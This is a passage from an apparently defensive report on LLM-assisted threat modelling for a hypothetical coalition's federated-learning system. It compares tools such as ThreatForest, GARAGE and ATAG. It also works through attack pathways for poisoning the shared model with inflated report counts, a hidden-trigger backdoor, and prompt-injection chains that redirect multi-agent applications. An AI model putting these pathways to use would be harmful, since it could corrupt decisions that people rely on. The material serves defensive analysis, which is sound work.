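**Using one prompt for everything** takes little effort and lets the model process the whole system at once, but the answer can take almost any shape. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises an answer in which Anthropic's Claude audited a short program and wrote a threat model in response to one request. The list of "assets at risk" mixed things an attacker might want, ways of attacking and the effects of an attack. The post calls the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". For the coalition,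 a similar list might contain "the aggregator", "poisoned updates" and "loss of trust" as three entries of the same kind, which would prevent any sensible comparison with a reference list.

A vague request can also leave it unclear which method the model will use. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo the architecture of a simple application with loose instructions. The response gave the option of analysing either the whole system or one component and included a question about which threat catalogue to follow, but it didn't make clear whether the model would use a method such as STRIDE. Tighter instructions would probably have solved both problems without splitting up the task.

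**One component and one STRIDE type at a time** is the traditional method. In the version that *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes, analysts also rate each threat's impact and likelihood, and they record the remaining risk of any threat they accept. A modest diagram of the coalition has 20 elements:

- four report archives
- four training servers
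- eight flows between members and the aggregator
- the aggregator
- the summarising service
- the field units
- the duty officer

Asking six questions about each of the 20 elements produces 120 questions. Analysts usually reduce the number by asking only about the threat types that apply to each kind of element. For example, they check a data flow for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, but an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation. A common version of this method leaves the coalition with 76 questions.

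A language model can answer 76 questions quickly. People still have to read the answers, but the grid lets analysts see what they have covered. If nobody has asked about denial of service at the aggregator, for example, that cell is empty. The same gap would be harder to see in a free-form list.

The grid can still miss threats that arise only when components interact. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* reports this limitation from a study of a test system for electricity grids, where STRIDE worked well on single components. The false report count is one such threat. D is a genuine member, its message arrives unaltered and its channel works as designed, so questions about the channel alone may not reveal anything wrong. The harm arises because the aggregator trusts a number that only D can verify. *TRACE* makes the related criticism that STRIDE's types don't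 cover who the actor is or whether the action was authorised. A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction examines the sender, the receiver and the flow together, so it is more likely to find the problem.

**Retrieval from catalogues** gives the analysis model knowledge it may lack. Software splits a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the system description or the analyst's question, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest. This helps most with AI-specific attacks. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes an earlier tool, ThreatFinderAI, that adds items such as pre-trained models and prompts to the diagram so analysts can examine them like any other component.

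*Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025) extends ThreatFinderAI with a retrieval system that needs only a data flow diagram, so it can be used early in development, when little else exists. The system identifies threats in one step and validates them in another, which lets an evaluator see which step is failing. A coalition would want to know that too. But a data flow diagram alone would not show that D's report count goes unchecked, and even a good catalogue would not supply that information.

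ThreMoLIA, which researchers at Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology are developing with the telecoms company Ericsson, takes the opposite approach to documents. It is designed to collect requirements, architecture diagrams, earlier threat models and eventually monitoring data from the running system. Jedrzejewski and colleagues expect problems with this, because too much retrieved text can bury important details or overflow the model's input. Companies also use their own terms and draw their diagrams differently, and four armed forces would differ at least as much.

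The version that Adamov, Fucci and colleagues tested in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 and took architecture, data flow diagrams and descriptions as input. Extra project documentation improved its coverage of known weaknesses on one of the two test applications, although coverage was slightly lower with the second addition than with the first.

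Retrieval also inherits any gaps in the catalogue, such as those that Foundjem and colleagues found in ATLAS.

**A chain of specialised agents** divides the work between several language model calls, each with its own instructions, and places checks between them. Reviewers can inspect the intermediate results and correct errors in the description before the system generates dozens of threats from it. ThreMoLIA's design first tests whether the output has the requested format, then tests relationships that ought to hold between outputs. For example, renaming the aggregator in the description shouldn't change the threats to it. The 2026 version also uses a language model to remove hallucinated threats automatically. This saves reviewers time, but they wouldn't see a mistaken deletion, so a coalition should keep the deleted threats for inspection.

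### ThreatForest

The most detailed account of such a chain comes from Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, whose system ThreatForest analyses cloud applications. It works through these stages:

1. **Scanner.** A language model reads the application's code and fills in a form covering the cloud provider, technologies, services, log-in methods, data flows and deployment. A conventional program checks that every required field has an entry.
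2. **First human review.** A specialist confirms the form or corrects it.
3. **Second human review.** An interviewing agent asks the specialist how far deployment has progressed, follows up with more specific questions, and adds the answers to the form with a confidence score.
4. **Threat statements.** Another agent writes each threat in a fixed pattern: an actor, with some access or knowledge, takes an action, which has an impact on the system and a wider consequence. A program checks that the parts are present and that the threat refers to components on the scanner's form.
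5. **Third human review.** The specialist judges whether each threat makes sense, has the right priority or is a false alarm, and whether any threats are missing. Written comments go back to the agent for another attempt.
6. **Expansion.** For each threat separately, agents build an attack tree (a branching diagram of the steps towards the attacker's goal), match the steps to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and write countermeasures. A final program compiles the report.

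When an automatic check finds a structural error, the system returns the work to the agent that produced it, with a limit on the total number of attempts. These checks use no language model, so they give the same result every time. They catch missing fields and broken references, but Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't catch a well-formed statement that is wrong.

The fixed pattern addresses the muddle that Shostack + Friends criticise by separating targets, methods and effects. It also suits threat design because the impact can describe the effect on the software, such as a distorted summary, while the consequence can describe the effect on a military task.

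#### Results on seven applications

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including a chatbot, a healthcare system and a factory system, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. It produced 12 threats for every application, which is odd because the number of attack steps ranged from 116 to 333, with an average of about 240. The constant 12 seems to come from the instructions or the model's tendencies rather than from the number of threats each application faced, so a coalition can't infer from a list of 12 that the search is complete.

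On a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good, the threat statements scored 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the countermeasures 0.68. Only 29 percent of the matches between steps and catalogued techniques were defensible. ThreatForest matches them by comparing lists of numbers that represent their texts, much as retrieval does, and texts with similar numbers can describe different things. In one example, it paired an insider's existing database permissions with a technique for running code.

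The threat statements scored 0.72 for relevance to the application and 0.59 for technical accuracy. The most common defect was a reference to technology that wasn't on the scanner's form. This is the same invented architecture problem, even though ThreatForest has a check against it. The check probably covers the components a threat formally lists, while the inventions occur in the surrounding prose. Leo and colleagues did not separately measure how often ThreatForest hallucinates.

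The raters were language models. Three scored each item from different angles, and a fourth could confirm or lower the scores but not raise them. Human review of the ratings was optional and did not produce the published figures. A judge from another model family rescored 56 items. On the five-grade questions, its grade was within one of the panel's 97.6 percent of the time but identical only about half the time. It also gave higher scores than the panel, so the panel probably wasn't inflating ThreatForest's results. Both could still miss the same problems, and without a reference list neither could measure how many real threats ThreatForest had missed.

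#### One call instead of many

Leo and colleagues also gave the whole task to the same model in a single conversation. They kept the required output format and the tools for reading code, but removed the specialised agents, the checks between them and the number-based matching. The same panel scored the results.

| Measure (average per application) | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
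| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching to techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The single call did better on the quality of most items and only slightly worse on attack trees. It also more than doubled the matching score by naming the technique directly, which suggests that ThreatForest's designers could fix matching, its worst weakness, while keeping the chain.

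ThreatForest's clear advantage over the single call was coverage, in the sense of volume. It produced nearly three times as many attack steps and a more uniform level of detail, whereas the single call explored some applications much less deeply than others. The extra steps may describe more real dangers or the same dangers at greater length. ThreatForest also develops each threat separately, so if one stolen account makes two attacks possible, it models that account twice.

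For a coalition, the difference in cost is trivial. The better reason to use a chain is that D's engineers could correct the description of D's network before the analysis model writes any threats. But Leo and colleagues didn't measure how much their human reviews improved the results, and a coalition could also review the description before a single call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so a stronger model might narrow the gap in coverage or improve both methods.

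### Models adapted to security

A coalition might not want to send its system description to a commercial service. It could instead run a small model on its own computers, and some small models have extra training in security or telecommunications. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) examined whether that extra training helps.

Eight language models, with one to eight billion parameters, were given descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and had to assign each threat to one or more STRIDE types. Varying the prompts and the method of generating answers gave 52 configurations. People checked all the outputs by hand.

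The main score was a penalised F1. Ordinary F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Pourhanifeh and colleagues multiplied it by the share of usable answers, so that a model couldn't score well by answering a few threats correctly and giving unusable answers for the rest. The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco built from the same family with additional security training. Each model gave one answer per threat. "Chat format" means the message layout the model was trained on.

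| Prompt | Model | Accuracy | Invalid answers | Penalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, chat format | General | 67% | 0% | 54% |
| No examples, chat format | Security | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| Examples, chat format | General | 56% | 0% | 56% |
| Examples, chat format | Security | 64% | 0% | 63% |
| Examples, plain text | General | 72% | 0% | 69% |
| Examples, plain text | Security | 53% | 17% | 49% |

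Security training improved results with one prompt and worsened them with the others. The general model's 69 percent was the best result in the experiment, but that configuration still missed 3 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones.

Six threats and six types make 36 yes-or-no decisions, of which 22 should be "no". A program that always answered "no" would be 61 percent accurate. One that ticked every type for every threat would have an F1 of 56 percent, and only 8 of the 52 configurations had a higher F1.

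Invalid answers were a bigger problem for the smallest models, reaching 70 percent in one configuration. Some answers were blank or contained code, some used labels outside STRIDE, and others gave an explanation that contradicted the label. One telecoms model with a billion parameters had the highest accuracy, 83 percent, but four of its six answers were invalid, so the figure is based on two threats.

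None of the models expressed uncertainty or declined to classify a threat, but the prompt asked only for the applicable types. A coalition should add "cannot tell from the description" as a permitted answer. Pourhanifeh and colleagues also recommend listing the allowed types, supplying a template for the answer, and keeping the label separate from any explanation.

This experiment tested classification, which is a small part of threat design. If an analysis model finds the false report count but misclassifies it as spoofing, the threat is still on the list. An invalid answer does more damage in a chain of agents, because the next stage needs output it can read. The models tested were small, and much larger open models exist. The results are a reason not to rely on specialised training to make up for size, but they are weak evidence of how the best available models would perform.

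### One component from description to threats

D's update channel shows how a description becomes a list of threats. The coalition's engineers might describe it as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The link from D's training server to the aggregator |
| Data carried | D's new parameters and its declared report count |
| Trust boundary | Data leaves D's network and enters A's |
| Control | D runs the training server; A runs the aggregator |
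| Existing check | The aggregator confirms that the update came from D's server |
| Missing check | Nobody verifies the report count |
| Dependent task | Planning supply convoys from the morning summary |
| Unknown | Whether encryption protects the whole link; whether A deletes individual updates |

Using ThreatForest's pattern, an analysis model might return three statements:

1. An intruder with control of D's training server can send altered parameters with an inflated report count, which gives D too much weight in the shared model, resulting in summaries that play down fuel shortages and a convoy that leaves too late.
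2. An intruder with an administrator's account at A can reconstruct text from D's individual updates, which exposes parts of D's reports, resulting in an adversary learning which mountain depots are short of fuel.
3. An eavesdropper with access to the link can copy D's fuel reports on their way to the aggregator, which exposes the position of D's units, resulting in attacks on its supply convoys.

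The first statement follows from the missing check. The second depends partly on whether A keeps old updates, which A's engineers have to find out, because an intruder could collect far more if it does. The third is wrong because D's reports never travel over the link, which carries only parameters and a count.

A check like ThreatForest's would probably accept the third statement, because all five parts are present and the link, D and the aggregator all exist. The coalition can catch the error by requiring each statement to name the data involved in a separate field and having a program compare that field with the description. The program would flag the third statement because "fuel reports" isn't among the data that the link carries.

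It should return the statement for correction instead of deleting it, because a similar threat is real. If encryption doesn't cover the whole link, an eavesdropper could copy D's update and try to reconstruct text from it, as the intruder at A does in the second statement. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti say in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description is tailored to the system and includes an argument for why the threat matters, the specific design flaw and a proposed remedy. The pattern covers only some of this. The first statement, for instance, still needs a likelihood and a remedy, such as a limit, agreed in advance by all four members, on each member's share of the average.

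D's engineers should see the flagged statement too, since the program can only compare it with the description they wrote. For example, if their software attaches sample reports to its error messages, fuel reports cross the link, so the description is wrong and the eavesdropping threat is real.

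## Building attack pathways and checking them

A threat statement compresses an attack into one sentence. The first statement about D's update channel begins with an intruder who already controls D's training server, although getting that control may be the hardest part. It then jumps from altered parameters to a convoy that leaves too late. An attack pathway fills in the missing steps so that people who know the system can identify any that would fail.

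### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. The division stops at actions simple enough for someone to judge.

Suppose an adversary wants the morning summary to hide a fuel shortage. A small tree for this goal has two routes:

- **Goal (OR):** the morning summary hides a fuel shortage
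  - **Route 1 (AND):** corrupt the shared model
    - get into D's training server (probability 0.5)
    - get a harmful update into the shared model (probability 0.4)
  - **Route 2:** plant text in a field report that makes the model leave the shortage out (probability 0.1)

Route 1 needs both steps, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Here 0.4 has to be the chance of the second step once the first has succeeded. The adversary fails only if both routes fail, so if the routes are independent, the chance of reaching the goal is

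1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

The routes may not be independent. A program that compared each summary with the raw fuel messages could defeat both, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. The total would be 0.2 if Route 2 worked only when Route 1 did, and 0.3 if the two never worked on the same occasion.

The three starting probabilities matter more, and they are invented. A real coalition would have little better basis for its estimates, because no federation of this kind is publicly known to be in service and so there is no history of attacks to count. Past attacks would also be a poor guide to the next one, since an adversary studies the defences and picks the weakest point. Laboratory rates exist for some steps, but they depend heavily on the conditions, just as the FedGraph results depended on the number of hostile members. Errors in the estimates also compound. If both figures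 for Route 1 are 0.2 too high, correcting them lowers the total to 0.15, and if both are 0.2 too low, correcting them raises it to 0.48.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, replace probabilities with a score for effort. They build attack graphs from the logs of security tests run by AI agents. For each step, they measure the number of messages, the amount of text and the computing cost between that point in the log and the next weakness. These quantities are easy to measure, but they reflect how hard the testing software worked rather than how likely an adversary is to succeed. The direction of the scale is also unclear, because the researchers write that a higher score means more effort, but their formulas give the highest scores to the shortest routes.

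The structure of an attack tree is more reliable than its probabilities. Blocking either step of Route 1 closes that route and leaves Route 2 open, whatever the probabilities are.

### Attack graphs

An attack tree has to repeat any step that serves two goals. An intruder on D's training server could corrupt an update or copy D's reports, so trees like ThreatForest's would show the break-in under both goals. An attack graph shows the break-in once, with an arrow to each result.

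*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between state graphs and attribute graphs. Each node in a state graph describes the whole system after the attacker's latest move, while each node in an attribute graph is a single fact, such as "the intruder controls D's server". Twenty true-or-false facts have more than a million (2²⁰) combinations, and a state graph could need a node for every one. An attribute graph needs only 20 nodes for the facts, plus some for the attacker's actions, so a person can review it.

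Graphs can also contain loops. Suppose a password stored on A's server opens D's server, and a password stored on D's opens A's. An attacker on either server could then reach the other, but still has no way in from outside. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that language models sometimes draw loops even when told not to, so their software uses only routes that never visit a node twice.

Their software also repairs disconnected graphs by joining each separate piece to the starting point with an extra arrow. This is reasonable for the log of a finished test, which has one beginning. But for a system that nobody has attacked yet, the extra arrow would represent a way in that nobody has found. A coalition should instead send the disconnected piece back for correction.

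### From one threat to a series of steps

To draft a pathway, the analysis model needs the threat statement, the system description and an instruction to give each step a precondition and a result. The precondition is what must already be true, and the result is what becomes true afterwards. For the threat to D's update channel, the model might return this:

| Step | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
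| 1. The intruder breaks into D's training server | The intruder can reach the server from outside | The intruder controls D's training |
| 2. The intruder trains D's copy to play down fuel shortages | The intruder controls D's training | D's update carries the change |
| 3. The intruder inflates D's report count and sends the update | Nobody verifies the count | D's update has too much weight |
| 4. The aggregator combines the updates | It uses plain averaging | All four members receive the altered model |
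| 5. The model summarises the morning's reports | The change has survived averaging | The summary plays down a shortage |
| 6. The headquarters plans its convoys | The duty officer has no other fuel figures | A convoy leaves too late |

Every precondition should come from the system description or the result of an earlier step. The precondition of step 1 comes from neither. The engineers described who runs D's server and what it sends, but not whether outsiders can reach it, so the analysis model has made an assumption. A reader could easily miss that assumption in a paragraph of fluent prose.

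### GARAGE

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models draft pathways for attacks on cars. One of the four authors works at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, but the cars were civilian.

Their system, also named GARAGE, draws on 12,786 recorded software vulnerabilities and 140 documents about security incidents. Language models extract components, weaknesses and the links between them from these records. The system stores the results in a network of about 8,800 items and a searchable set of summaries. To analyse a car, it looks up the car's components in both, then gives a language model the findings and the layout of the car's internal networks. The model returns an attack graph.

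When the records conflict, GARAGE treats a known weakness as still present unless evidence about that exact make, model and year shows otherwise. This caution suits a defender, though it probably causes some false alarms.

Pi and colleagues tested the system on four published attacks, against a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. When analysing each car, they withheld the records of its attack from the system and removed the make and model from the queries. Eight language models each drafted ten graphs per car, making 320 in all. Three experts reconstructed the real attacks as references, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged the drafts against them.

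#### One broken step voids the rest

The judge gave each graph a feasibility score based on whether an attacker could get from one end of the pathway to the other. A valid step scored 1 and a partly valid step scored 0.5. A broken step scored 0, as did every step after it. The feasibility score was the average step score multiplied by 60.

Suppose a pathway has five steps. The first two are valid, the third is partly valid and the fourth is broken. The fifth is void even if it would have worked on its own, so the pathway earns

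(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 × 60 = 30

out of 60 points. The transitions between neighbouring steps can earn another 30 points, and the judge deducts up to 20 for impossibilities, such as crossing a trust boundary with no means of doing so. (These parts add up to 90, although Pi and colleagues give the scores out of 100.)

Under this rule, an early mistake loses far more points than a late one. A pathway with four valid steps and one broken step earns 48 of the 60 points if the broken step comes last, and none if it comes first. This makes sense when judging a single pathway, because an attacker who can't get into D's server can't send an update from it. But a defender shouldn't discard the later steps, because even if D's engineers prove that nobody can reach the server from outside, a disloyal administrator could still start the pathway at step 2.

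The judge also gave a knowledge score, which credits each correctly identified step even if an earlier step is broken. The judge seems to have applied the feasibility rule loosely. It marked the second step as broken in nine of GPT-5.2's ten Jeep graphs, so the last step should have been void in at least nine, but it marked the last step as broken in only six.

#### Scores by model

| Model | Open weights | Feasibility | Knowledge |
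|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No | 64.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | No | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 55.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-coder | Yes | 48.3 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 41.1 | 48.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 34.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 29.8 | 40.9 |

The five models with open weights, which a coalition could run on its own computers, averaged 39 for feasibility, compared with 59 for the three closed models. Some of the open models identified the parts of an attack but assembled them badly. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 12.5 points lower for feasibility than for knowledge.

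Claude was both the top scorer and the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. Pi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash rescore the graphs for two of the cars. The three judges ranked the graphs similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 for feasibility, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement supports the broad order of the models but doesn't rule out some bias.

About 77 percent of the graphs contained at least one invented element, such as a non-existent protocol or vulnerability number. The rate was 52.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and 95 percent for Qwen3-coder, the open model with the best feasibility score. A coalition that used Qwen3-coder for privacy would have to check nearly every graph for invented elements.

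#### Where the models needed experts

Pi and colleagues conclude that language models can write tactical scenarios, meaning the general course of an attack, but need human experts for the low-level details. Their main evidence is the difference between the cars.

| Car | Average feasibility | Reference steps matched |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i3 | 66.4 | 89% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 47.1 | 53% |
| Nissan Leaf | 39.2 | 35% |
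| Jeep Cherokee | 33.9 | 39% |

The experts' BMW graph referred to general features such as a USB interface and a central gateway, which a model can infer from other cars. The Jeep and Nissan graphs named particular files and software libraries.

Performance also varied between steps of the pathway. The models gave an at least partly valid account of how the attacker got in 95 percent of the time, and of the final effect on the vehicle 99 percent of the time. They gave one only 15 percent of the time for how the attacker got code to run, and 33 percent of the time for how the attacker kept a channel open to control it.

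The Jeep attack shows how much these middle steps matter. One step required reprogramming a second chip from the first. Claude got this right in five of ten graphs and Gemini in four, while the other six models never did. Another step depended on how that car's software stored its files, and none of the 80 Jeep graphs got it fully right. GPT-5.2 had the best score on the BMW, 83.9, but scored only 40.6 on the Jeep. In nine of its ten Jeep graphs, it assumed ordinary web traffic where the car used a different service, and this early error made much of the rest of each graph invalid.

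In the coalition's case, an analysis model would probably describe the break-in at D and the late convoy convincingly but be less reliable about steps 2 to 4. Those steps depend on the training software at D and the aggregator's settings at A, so engineers from both members need to review them.

The difference between the cars is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The experts chose how much detail to put in each reference, and a vague reference is easier to match. Pi and colleagues also calculate the match rate from the judge's verdicts on the models' graphs, so it partly measures the models' success and can't fully explain it. A coalition that wrote its own references in general terms would get higher scores even if its pathways were no better.

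It is also unclear how much the models were reasoning about unfamiliar attacks. When Pi and colleagues removed the knowledge base, average feasibility was 47.8, compared with 46.6 for the full system, so the models did about as well using only what they had learned in training. They may have used general knowledge about cars, but they may also have recalled the attacks themselves, which are famous, since a detailed description can identify a car without naming it. Pi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the knowledge base is the main influence on performance, which is hard to reconcile with this test. Their better argument for keeping it is that reviewers can trace a step back to a record, although they haven't measured how often this is possible.

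The descriptions of the cars came from public technical reports. If these included reports of the attacks, the descriptions would already have emphasised the components involved. A military federation has no famous attacks that could appear in a model's training data and no published account of its weak points, so the model would probably score lower there.

### Comparison with experts' graphs

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a more favourable result, with language models finding 70 to 90 percent of the key nodes in graphs drawn by human experts.

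The sample was five logs from tests of commercial websites. Two outside specialists drew the reference graphs, taking 30 to 90 minutes on each. Five models drew theirs in under a minute and identified the security flaw in 24 of 25 graphs. One of the models is from Alias Robotics, the Spanish company where most of the researchers work.

The 70 to 90 percent range can't apply to all the nodes in every graph. For the first website, the expert drew nine nodes while three of the models drew four, five and six. Even if all of these models' nodes matched the expert's, they would have found only 44, 56 and 67 percent. The software also limited each graph's size according to the length of the log, which for this 72-message log meant at most about eight nodes. Perhaps only some of the expert's nodes counted as key, or the range is a rough average.

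The task was also much easier than threat design, which has no record of events to draw on. Each log recorded a completed test, including the discovery of the flaw, so the models mainly had to summarise events in order. GARAGE is closer to what the coalition needs, since its models had only a description of the car and general knowledge to work from.

### Checking preconditions by logic

A coalition won't have an expert's reference for most pathways, but a program can still check whether each step's preconditions hold. MulVAL, an open-source tool for drawing attack graphs, does this with facts and rules. A fact is a statement about the system, for example that nobody verifies the report count. Gandhi and colleagues give the form of a rule as

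L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

where L₀ is the conclusion and L₁ to Lₙ are the preconditions. If all the preconditions are true, so is the conclusion. A rule for steps 3 and 4 of the coalition's pathway might be:

*the shared model is altered* :- *D's update carries a harmful change*, *nobody verifies the report count*, *the aggregator uses plain averaging*

In effect, the program applies every rule whose preconditions hold, adds the conclusions to its facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. If the attacker's goal is among the conclusions, the program draws a graph of how the attacker could reach it. If a precondition is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and any later step that depends on it fails too. GARAGE's scoring follows the same principle, but in this program the later steps can still succeed if a second route leads to the same conclusion.

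The same facts and rules always give the same result, so a proposed defence is easy to test. The coalition can delete the fact "nobody verifies the report count" and see which pathways disappear. In this example, the rule would no longer apply, but the coalition would learn only that the rule is too narrow. D's update could still do harm at its proper weight of one tenth, which needs a separate rule.

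Missing information is a more serious problem, because the program assumes a fact is false if nobody has entered it. If the coalition doesn't know whether outsiders can reach D's server and leaves the fact out, the whole pathway won't appear in the graph. The coalition should therefore run the check twice for every item listed as unknown in the system description, once with the fact and once without it.

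#### ATAG

Gandhi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel extended MulVAL to applications in which several language models pass work to one another. In their tool, ATAG, the facts cover which model receives outside input, which models communicate, each model's known weaknesses and which safeguards are missing.

The researchers tried ATAG on a travel planner and an automatic email responder. In the travel planner, an attacker's text enters through the first model, leads the second to a website that the attacker controls, and causes the third to send the traveller to a dangerous place. ATAG reproduced both this attack and the one on the email responder. But the researchers had written rules for exactly these attacks, so the case studies show only that ATAG can represent known attacks, not that it can find new ones.

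Any tool of this kind is limited mainly by its rules. A language model could draft them, but if the same model also drafted the pathway, the same misunderstanding could affect both. People should approve each rule, which is less work than it sounds because a single rule about averaging applies to many pathways.

ATAG also scores pathways, using published success rates where they exist. It multiplies the scores of a rule's preconditions, much as an AND node does. Where several rules lead to the same goal, it takes the highest score instead of combining them. If each rule's own score is 1, this method would give the coalition's small tree a score of 0.2 instead of 0.28. The gap grows with the number of routes. An attacker who tries ten independent routes, each with a 0.1 probability of success, has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but ATAG's method would still give 0.1.

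### Steps that change a model's behaviour

Logic works well when a precondition is either true or false, such as whether the aggregator checks the report count. Step 5 of the coalition's pathway is harder to express this way. Whether the altered model plays down a shortage depends on the strength of the change, the other members' updates and the wording of that morning's reports, so it may do so on some mornings and not others.

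ATAG's logic treats a model's weakness as either present or absent, even if the database record includes a success rate, such as 64 percent for one attack on a small Llama 3 model. The database's 44 records cover 37 versions of language models and come from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. A record for a particular version may also not be useful to the coalition, because each round of federated learning changes the shared model.

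Safeguards have the same problem. In the travel planner, the first rule applies only if the model has no filter on its input. If someone records a filter, the first step fails and the whole attack disappears from the graph. But a real filter misses some attacks, so the program could show no pathway where one exists.

*SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles (and a different work from the federated learning benchmark of the same name), has a more realistic way to represent such steps. Its graphs treat an error in the vehicle's software as a node and grade it as low, medium or high on several qualities:

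- **Precision** is how exactly the attacker controls the error.
- **Continuity** is how consistently the error recurs.
- **Intensity** is how far the error exceeds ordinary faults.

The arrows between nodes have conditions. For example, a false obstacle makes a self-driving car brake hard only if it appears close to the car. Many attacks that succeed against one component may fail because a later condition isn't met. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine several sensors, where camera data might contradict a false reading from the laser scanner.

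In the coalition's step 5, precision would be whether the model plays down only fuel shortages or all shortages. Continuity would be whether it does so every morning or one morning in five, and intensity would be how much of the shortage it hides. Step 6 then requires the distortion to occur on the morning when the headquarters plans the convoy, and to be large enough to change the plan but too small for the duty officer to question.

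This extra realism makes automatic checking harder. Experts drew the survey's graphs by hand, and some conditions are notes such as "depends on scenarios", which a program can't evaluate. The coalition also can't work out the grades for step 5 from its system description. A logic tool can confirm that an intruder could get an altered model to all four members, but the coalition has to run that model on realistic reports to find out what it does to the summaries.

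## Estimating operational consequences and ranking threats

Running the altered model on realistic reports would show how often its summaries are wrong, but not how much the errors matter. A summary that leaves out a fuel shortage does no harm if nobody acts on it. To estimate the operational consequences, the coalition has to trace how the errors would affect decisions at headquarters.

### From a wrong summary to a late convoy

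| Link | What the coalition needs to find out | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | How often the summary hides or understates a shortage | Engineers who test the shared model |
| Decision | Which decisions use the summary, and what else the duty officer reads | Duty officers |
| Task | What a wrong decision delays or prevents | Supply planners |
| Fallback | How long a unit can manage without the delivery | The unit and its depot |

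The fallback can matter more than anything earlier in the chain. If a convoy leaves a day late, a battalion with three days of fuel in reserve can absorb the delay, but one with half a day's fuel may have to stop. The attack on the software is identical in both cases, so the coalition could not determine from technical analysis which case it faces.

An analysis model can draft the questions in this table and suggest tasks that the system description implies. Most of the answers have to come from people or operational plans. A model required to fill in the answers without these sources will probably invent them, just as models invent architecture when a description has gaps.

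### Counting the errors that get through

A simple calculation shows which of the missing answers matter most. The expected number of wrong supply decisions a day is

N × r × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of decisions, r is the share that rely on the summary, e is the share of those for which the summary is wrong, and c is the share of errors that human checks catch. Suppose the headquarters makes 50 supply decisions a day and 60 percent rely on the summary. If the summary is wrong for 2 percent of them and checks catch 80 percent of the errors, the result is 50 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.12, or about one wrong decision every eight days. An attack that raises the error rate to 10 percent has this effect:

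| Error rate | Uncaught errors a day, checks catch 80% | Uncaught errors a day, checks catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no attack) | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 10% (attack) | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The number of uncaught errors depends as much on the catch rate as on the attack. If the catch rate is 80 percent, a fivefold rise in the error rate has the same effect as a fall in the catch rate to zero, and the coalition could cancel out the attack completely by raising the catch rate to 96 percent. But the analysis model has no information about the catch rate, and the coalition may not have measured it.

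The two rates can also change together. Ordinary errors are often easy to spot, as when a depot appears to hold ten times its capacity, but an attacker would aim for errors that look normal. Suppose checks catch 80 percent of ordinary errors but only half of the planted ones. With 30 decisions a day relying on the summary, the headquarters still misses 0.12 ordinary errors a day, and the planted ones add 30 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 1.2. The total of 1.32 is eleven times the figure without the attack. A catch rate measured in peacetime is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

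Daily averages also hide the timing of an attack. Suppose a hidden trigger activates on one day in thirty and corrupts the summary that 30 decisions rely on. If checks catch half of the resulting wrong decisions, 15 get through that day. Averaged over the month, the trigger adds 0.5 wrong decisions a day, compared with 1.2 for the steady attack. But 15 wrong decisions on the first morning of an offensive could do far more damage than 15 spread over a month.

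Finally, only some uncaught errors affect operations. If one in ten of them delays a convoy that a unit urgently needs, 1.32 errors a day would cause about one such delay a week, compared with one every twelve weeks without the attack. A commander can use that estimate as long as it's clear how many of its inputs are guesses.

### A false report without an attacker

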